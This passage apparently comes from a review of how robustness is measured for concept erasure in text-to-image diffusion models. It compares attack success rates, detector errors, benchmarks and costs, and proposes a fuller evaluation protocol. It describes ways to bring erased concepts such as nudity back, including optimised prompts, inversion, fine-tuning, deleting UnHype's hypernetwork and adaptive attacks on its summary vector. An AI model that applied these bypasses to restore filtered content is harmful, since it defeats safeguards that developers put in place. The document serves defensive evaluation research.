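A developer choosing between MACE and AdvUnlearn would get opposite advice from two studies. Mansi and colleagues report that MACE resists both attacks slightly better, while Xiang and colleagues report that both attacks succeed against MACE about four times as often as against AdvUnlearn.

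Agreement between papers can also mislead, because they may be repeating the same measurement. *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) also reports the 3.40% but cites *STEREO* as the source, and Miksa and colleagues probably took it from there too. The three papers therefore probably contain only one measurement. That test probably used fewer than 95 prompts, since no whole number of successes out of 95 gives 3.40% (three give 3.16% and four give 4.21%).

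Several baseline figures in the TRuST paper match those in older papers to the decimal place, including 21.1% for AdvUnlearn, 76.1% for ESD and 65.5% for RECE under UnlearnDiffAtk. The TRuST paper either copied these figures or attacked the same public models again. The older papers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and TRuST runs on version 1.5, so the paper may be comparing it with baselines from a different model. In the same table, AdvUnlearn produces nudity on 26% of ordinary I2P prompts, compared with 17.9% for the unerased model. Erasure is unlikely to have added nudity, so either the two figures come from different prompt sets or one is a misprint.

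### Where the differences come from

The base model affects attack success even before erasure. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against the unerased model 79.7% of the time in the TRuST paper and 90.27% of the time in the BARRIER paper, so their baselines differ by about ten points.

Xiang and colleagues also used 142 I2P prompts for this attack, while the 3.40% comes from a test with 95 prompts. This difference probably can't explain the whole gap for AdvUnlearn. If all 95 prompts were among the 142, about 30 of the 33 successes that Xiang and colleagues counted would have to come from the other 47.

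Researchers also count attempts differently. An optimised attack produces many candidate prompts, and a tester who generates an image from each will find more successes than one who tries only the last. A longer search also yields more successes.

A comprehensive evaluation would also need to identify the exact erased model it tests. "MACE" and "AdvUnlearn" are names of procedures, and two teams that follow the same procedure with different settings get different models. SAeUron's results relative to ESD's, for example, differ widely between two papers. In the BARRIER paper, SAeUron's FID is 14.37, slightly better than ESD's. When Xiahou and colleagues ran both methods on the same base model, SAeUron's FID averaged 267, about three times worse than ESD's 87. The two papers calculate FID on different images, so the scores can be compared only within each paper.

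The published details aren't enough to determine how much each of these causes contributes to the disagreement. That would take a new experiment in which one team changes one factor at a time.

### What 95 prompts can show

UnHype's result under UnlearnDiffAtk is zero successes in 95 attempts, which sounds like complete protection. If the true success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is

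$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an attack fails in all 95 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3.1%, using a one-sided 95% confidence bound. Ring-A-Bell succeeded once in 95 attempts against UnHype, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.9%.

Small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is more robust. STEREO's 4.21% attack success rate under UnlearnDiffAtk means that four attacks out of 95 succeeded, compared with none for UnHype. If the two methods were equally robust, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 12% of the time.

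An attack success rate of a few percent can still matter because attackers can try again. At 2% per attempt, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success. At 3.1%, the chance is 79%. A developer who reports 2% should state what counted as one attempt, since it could be a single image from a fixed prompt or a search that tried a hundred prompts.

To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 attempts without a success. For 1%, the number is 299, and for 0.1% it is nearly 3,000. Generating several images from each prompt helps less than it seems to. With $m$ images from each of $n$ prompts, the sample is worth roughly

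$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts, where $\rho$ is the correlation between images from the same prompt. If $\rho$ were 0.3, ten images from each of 150 prompts would be worth about 405 attempts, not 1,500.

### What the detector counts

Most papers on unlearning nudity use NudeNet, but they count different body parts. Mansi and colleagues ignore bellies and feet, while the usual I2P count includes both, along with armpits. *UnHype* reports the number of detections for each body part over all 4,703 I2P prompts, so we can see how much this choice changes the total. The last column of the table below leaves out armpits, bellies and feet.

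| Model | All eight body parts | Buttocks, breasts and genitals only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 743 | 362 |
| MACE | 111 | 36 |
| AdvUnlearn | 28 | 2 |
| SAeUron | 18 | 8 |
| STEREO | 9 | 5 |
| UnHype | 8 | 4 |

Half of what is counted as nudity in the original model's images is armpits, bellies and feet. When these are included, UnHype comes first and AdvUnlearn is well behind SAeUron. AdvUnlearn comes first if they are left out, though the entries in its row add up to 23 and the paper gives a total of 28. The differences among the best four methods are in any case too small to rank them.

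Detectors also make mistakes, and the effect depends on the true rate. If a detector finds the concept in a share $s$ of the images that show it, and wrongly in a share $f$ of the images that don't, the measured rate $q$ is

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

If a detector has sensitivity $s = 90\%$ and false positive rate $f = 2\%$ (made-up but plausible values), a model with the concept perfectly erased will have a measured ASR of 2%. That is higher than several of the rates that recent papers present as improvements. With the same detector, a measured ASR of 80% means a true rate of 89%.

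In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared four detectors with the majority verdict of three annotators, who labelled each of 8,015 images for nudity, violence and horror. They chose a model that answers questions about pictures, partly because NudeNet recognises only exposed body parts. But all of the images came from unerased Stable Diffusion 1.4. Erased models often produce distorted or half-formed images, especially under attack, and a detector that matches human labels on ordinary pictures may not match them on those.

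Xiahou and colleagues found mismatches of this kind. By their classifier, ESD removed parachutes from 82.8% of images made in four steps, an unusually good result, but when they looked at the images, they found dense, abstract, cartoonish scenes. They also report that their Van Gogh classifier doesn't always match human judgement. It failed to detect the style in 57.7% of one-step images from the unmodified model, so ESD's score of 59.0% on the same test shows almost no erasure.

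Sometimes the detector works correctly but the definition of a successful attack is wrong. Xiang and colleagues noticed that words learned from Van Gogh's paintings often produced portraits of the painter instead of pictures in his style. A style classifier counts these portraits as failed attacks, even though they would be successes if the goal of unlearning were to erase Van Gogh altogether.

Measurements taken inside the network have the same problems. Xiahou and colleagues propose a Feature Overlap score, which compares the 20 most active autoencoder features before and after erasure. A score of 1 means all of them changed for the erased concept and none changed for other prompts. Their own model with parachutes erased scores 0.85, yet the classifier still finds parachutes in 54% of its images. ConceptPrune, which switches off neurons tied to the concept, averages only 0.58 but was the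 most resistant to adversarial prompts in the same paper. Xiahou and colleagues present the score as a diagnostic aid and warn that it may favour methods built on autoencoders, like theirs.

### Which attacks recent papers tried

The next table lists the attacks in the main results of six recent method papers, excluding ordinary I2P prompts. A dash means the main results include no attack of that type.

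| Method | Prompts | Learned words | Partial images or added noise | Chosen starting noise | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnHype | Ring-A-Bell, UnlearnDiffAtk | – | – | – | – |
| Concept Acupuncturist | MMA-Diffusion, UnlearnDiffAtk | – | – | – | – |
| BARRIER | Ring-A-Bell, UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept Inversion | – | – | – |
| PARSE | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept Inversion | – | – | – |
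| HiRM | Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion, UnlearnDiffAtk | – | Completion, extra noise | – | – |
| TRuST | Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion, P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk | – | – | – | 16-bit rounding, 30 training steps |

No method has results in more than two of the five columns, and none has been tested against attacks that choose the starting noise. The missing tests matter most for UnHype, because its design suggests how some of them would turn out.

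UnHype uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds a small correction, the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

Other methods train one such correction and apply it to every prompt. UnHype trains a second network, a hypernetwork $H$, to generate a new correction for each prompt. The hypernetwork's input is $c$, a single vector from CLIP that summarises the prompt. The correction should steer the image towards a replacement, such as a forest instead of a cat, if the prompt is about the erased concept, and should be close to zero otherwise.

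To avoid training a separate correction for every concept first, Wójcik and colleagues teach the hypernetwork to imitate fine-tuning one step at a time:

$$L_{\text{remove}} = \left\|\,H(c, s+1) - H(c, s) + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_s} L_{\text{task}}\,\right\|_2^2$$

Here $\theta_s = H(c, s)$ is the correction after $s$ imagined training steps, $L_{\text{task}}$ is an erasure loss much like ESD's, and $\eta$ is the step size. The loss is zero when moving from $s$ to $s+1$ changes the correction exactly as a real training step would. A second loss keeps the correction at its starting value for harmless prompts.

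Wójcik and colleagues erased 100 celebrities with one hypernetwork. A detector then recognised the erased celebrities in 0.46% of images and still recognised 86.35% of the celebrities they had kept. Their model with nudity erased has a slightly better FID and CLIP score than the original model, but those scores don't reflect that it also changes pictures of nude-coloured lipstick and naked mole rats.

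On Stable Diffusion, UnHype applies the correction only to the prediction for the prompt, while the prediction for an empty prompt comes from the original weights. TINA needs only the empty-prompt prediction, so it would in effect be attacking the original model. Anyone with a downloaded copy could also delete the hypernetwork to recover the original model. UnHype may be a good defence for a hosted service, but its scores of 0.00% and 1.05% don't measure how well it would work once released.

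Even for prompts, the 0.00% needs a stronger test. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that small changes to a prompt barely move its summary vector, so the correction stays on. But the hypernetwork receives only that summary, while the image generator receives a separate vector for every token. An attack designed for UnHype would look for prompts whose token vectors convey the erased concept but whose summary vector doesn't. The paper doesn't report such an attack or say whether UnlearnDiffAtk's gradients accounted for the hypernetwork.

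Xiahou and colleagues tested Concept Acupuncturist on SDXL-Turbo, a newer model that needs only one to four steps per image. The table gives the share of four-step images or attempts in which a detector found the concept.

| Model and input | Nudity | Van Gogh's style | Church | Parachute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unerased, ordinary prompts | 88.4% | 92.3% | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| Unerased, UnlearnDiffAtk | 36.6% | 14.1% | 44.3% | 29.2% |
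| Concept Acupuncturist, ordinary prompts | 2.4% | 37.5% | 29.6% | 54.0% |
| Concept Acupuncturist, UnlearnDiffAtk | 6.0% | 8.0% | 15.9% | 21.7% |

The attack did worse than direct prompts on three of the four concepts against the erased model, and on all four against the unerased model. The two tests use different prompts and perhaps different detectors, but gaps this large suggest that the attack hardly worked on SDXL-Turbo. Xiahou and colleagues say that such prompts transfer poorly between models, which suggests that these were optimised on a different one. A low ASR here is at least as much evidence of a weak attack as of a strong defence.

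### What the benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks should allow fairer comparisons, because one team runs every method under the same conditions. Chen and colleagues tested 13 methods, among the broadest selections, and covered violence and horror as well as nudity. They measured the percentage by which each method reduced the number of unsafe images.

Chen and colleagues' results differ sharply from those in most method papers. On ordinary prompts, ESD-u removed only 5.4% of unsafe images overall, and on one dataset, taken from the forum 4chan, it produced slightly more unsafe images than the original model. The ESD paper had reported an 83% cut in nudity. Chen and colleagues used ESD to erase 14 words at once, from "nudity" to "distorted face", and they suggest that its settings need adjusting for each concept. A method that works on a single word may do very little when a developer uses it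 to enforce a whole content policy.

Robustness also varied by theme. Under Ring-A-Bell, MACE removed 91.9% of nudity but only 59.5% of horror, and ESD-u removed 44.3% of nudity and 17.0% of horror. AdvUnlearn was more consistent, removing 92.1% and 83.6%.

MACE's strong result on nudity may reflect general damage to the model. When Chen and colleagues measured image quality, MACE had the worst FID of the 13 methods, at 51.24, and a CLIP score of 16.39, compared with about 25 for most others. A model whose images don't follow prompts closely will resist hostile prompts too. But they seem to have measured quality on a model with all three themes erased, and robustness on models with one theme erased each, so it is unclear whether the robust MACE model was also badly damaged.

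Their main results use only the Ring-A-Bell attack, so the study covers one of the six threat types. They write that earlier benchmarks tested neither robustness nor unrelated concepts, although the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark of Moon and colleagues tests both, again with Ring-A-Bell as the only attack. *M-ErasureBench* covers prompts, learned words and starting noise, but only for three methods and everyday objects. Lu and colleagues add partial images and test seven methods, but not on nudity or violence. The fine-tuning studies cover little besides changed weights. No existing benchmark runs all the threat types on the same erased models, so none can measure the worst-case ASR needed to claim full robustness.

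### Choosing the threat types

An adequate evaluation starts with a written claim in which the developer defines the concept, states how users will access the model, and sets the highest acceptable attack success rate and loss of utility. Fixing these in advance takes little effort and prevents the developer from choosing the thresholds after seeing the results.

The way the model reaches its users decides which attacks belong in the test.

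| Threat type | Hosted model | Released weights | Budget to state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | Yes | Yes | Images per prompt |
| Prompt, black-box | Yes | Yes | Queries per prompt |
| Prompt, white-box | Yes, with prompts transferred from a similar model | Yes | Search steps and restarts |
| Learned embeddings | Only if the service accepts them | Yes | Example pictures, learned words, search steps |
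| Image input | Only if users can upload pictures | Yes | Pictures, and how much of each the model keeps |
| Starting noise | Repeated tries with new seeds | Yes, if the developer claims removal | Seeds or search steps |
| Changed weights | Only if customers can fine-tune the model | Yes | Pictures, training steps, which weights |

Ordinary prompts belong in the list because, as the SDXL-Turbo results show, an attack can do worse than a plain request.

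Some developers will want to exclude attacks that change the weights, even when they evaluate a released model. Xiahou and colleagues explicitly exclude them, on the grounds that a provider isn't responsible for what others do to the weights. That may be fair, but it doesn't affect whether these attacks bring the concept back. A developer who takes this view can still claim robustness to prompts, and should say that the claim covers only prompts.

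### Making the attacks strong enough

Each threat type needs to be tested with several attacks, because any one of them may fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk are closely related, but neither is always stronger. In the nudity tests by Xiang and colleagues, UnlearnDiffAtk did better against MACE and P4D did better against RECE. Inversion methods differ even more. After STEREO had erased tench, the general-purpose method EasyInv recovered the fish 24% of the time, while TINA recovered it 72% of the time. A tester who used only EasyInv would have concluded that STEREO resists inversion fairly well.

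At least one attack of each type should be fully adaptive, meaning that someone has studied the defence and designed the attack around it. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, which Mansi and colleagues call adaptive, are a reasonable minimum, but neither exploits how TRuST works. For methods that change only one component, such as HiRM or AdvUnlearn, the first adaptive test on released weights is trivial, since it only requires putting the original component back. Designing adaptive attacks takes a skilled person's time, and researchers have little reason to look hard for flaws in their own defence, so ideally a different team would do this part.

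The tester should publish the budget for every attack and show how the attack success rate changes as the budget grows. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget, the final figure reflects when the tester stopped more than how robust the model is. Reporting the whole curve takes little extra computation, since a long search includes all the shorter ones.

Most papers lack controls. The easier control is to run every attack on the original model, which shows whether the attack works at all. An attack that produces the concept in only 14% of attempts on a model that can still draw it can't establish that a defence is strong. The opposite control is a model that never learned the concept. It has to be trained from scratch on filtered data, which takes far more compute than anything else in the evaluation, but many papers could share one such model covering a few standard concepts. Until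 one exists, inversion tests should at least include the random-weights control from *TINA+*.

### Images, concepts and models

Before using a detector, the tester should have people label a few hundred images from the erased models under each attack, and publish the detector's sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $f$ so that readers can correct the attack success rate (ASR). If $f$ is close to the claimed ASR, the tester needs either a better detector or people to check every flagged image. At low rates, few images are flagged, so checking them all takes little work.

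Claiming an ASR below 1% requires about 300 different prompts or target images for each threat type, and more if any attack succeeds. Each prompt should also be run with several seeds, since a prompt that is safe with one seed may fail with another. A developer claiming that the ASR is below the threshold for every threat type doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because the model has to pass all of them and extra tests make a false claim of robustness less likely.

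An evaluation should cover many concepts, because results for one are weak evidence about others. TINA's success rate against STEREO was 81% for nudity, 72% for tench and 44% for Van Gogh's style. A reasonable minimum would be ten concepts, with at least two each from objects, styles, people and harmful content. At least one should be diffuse, like horror. The tester should choose all the concepts before seeing which ones the method handles well.

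Most of the evidence on robustness concerns Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022, and methods don't always carry over to newer models. In Xiahou and colleagues' tests, ESD's average forgetting rate was 73% on version 1.4 but 17% on SDXL-Turbo with one step, slightly less than the unerased model's 18%. *UnHype* and *BARRIER* both include the newer FLUX.1, but their main results on that model use only ordinary I2P prompts. Testing newer models takes more computing power and preparation. Xiang and colleagues found no public erased version of the transformer-based generator they wanted to attack, so they had to make one.

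Utility and attack success rate (ASR) must be measured on the same checkpoint. Otherwise a developer can, even unintentionally, report robustness from an aggressive setting and image quality from a gentle one. Utility tests should include closely related concepts and prompts that combine several objects, because FID misses much of the damage to both. Publishing the checkpoint would let others test it and would settle disagreements like the one over MACE. For models trained to unlearn nudity, this carries little extra risk while the original weights are public.

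### Reporting, and the bill

An evaluation should report a model's ASR for each threat type, along with its average and worst case. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, STEREO's ASR over six attacks on nudity averages 27.0%, with a worst case of 81.0%. AdvUnlearn's averages 33.5%, with a worst case of 78.9%. STEREO looks better on average and AdvUnlearn looks better in the worst case, but the worst-case difference is only three prompts out of 142, which is too small to favor AdvUnlearn.

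The highest of several noisy measurements tends to be slightly too high, because chance has often raised the top attack's score. Repeating the strongest attack on new prompts and reporting the second result corrects for this. The correction matters only when two or more attacks are nearly tied.

A comprehensive evaluation would be expensive. UnlearnDiffAtk took 26 minutes per prompt in its original tests, so 300 prompts would take 130 GPU-hours. That is about $520 for one attack on one concept, at the $4 an hour that Xiahou and colleagues use as a typical price for an A100 GPU. Testing a single method with eight attacks of similar cost on ten concepts would take roughly 10,400 GPU-hours, or $42,000. The true figure is probably lower, because newer GPUs are faster and an attacker can reuse one learned word for many prompts. Still, TRuST needs only 43 minutes to erase a concept, so testing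 a method this way would cost hundreds of times more than applying it.

Weak methods would need much less testing. If an attack succeeds 70% of the time, about 20 attempts are enough to show that a model fails a 5% threshold, and a model that fails under one threat type fails in the worst case, whatever its results under the others. Testers can therefore start by running the attacks that have broken the most defences on a few dozen prompts, then run the full evaluation only on the models that pass.
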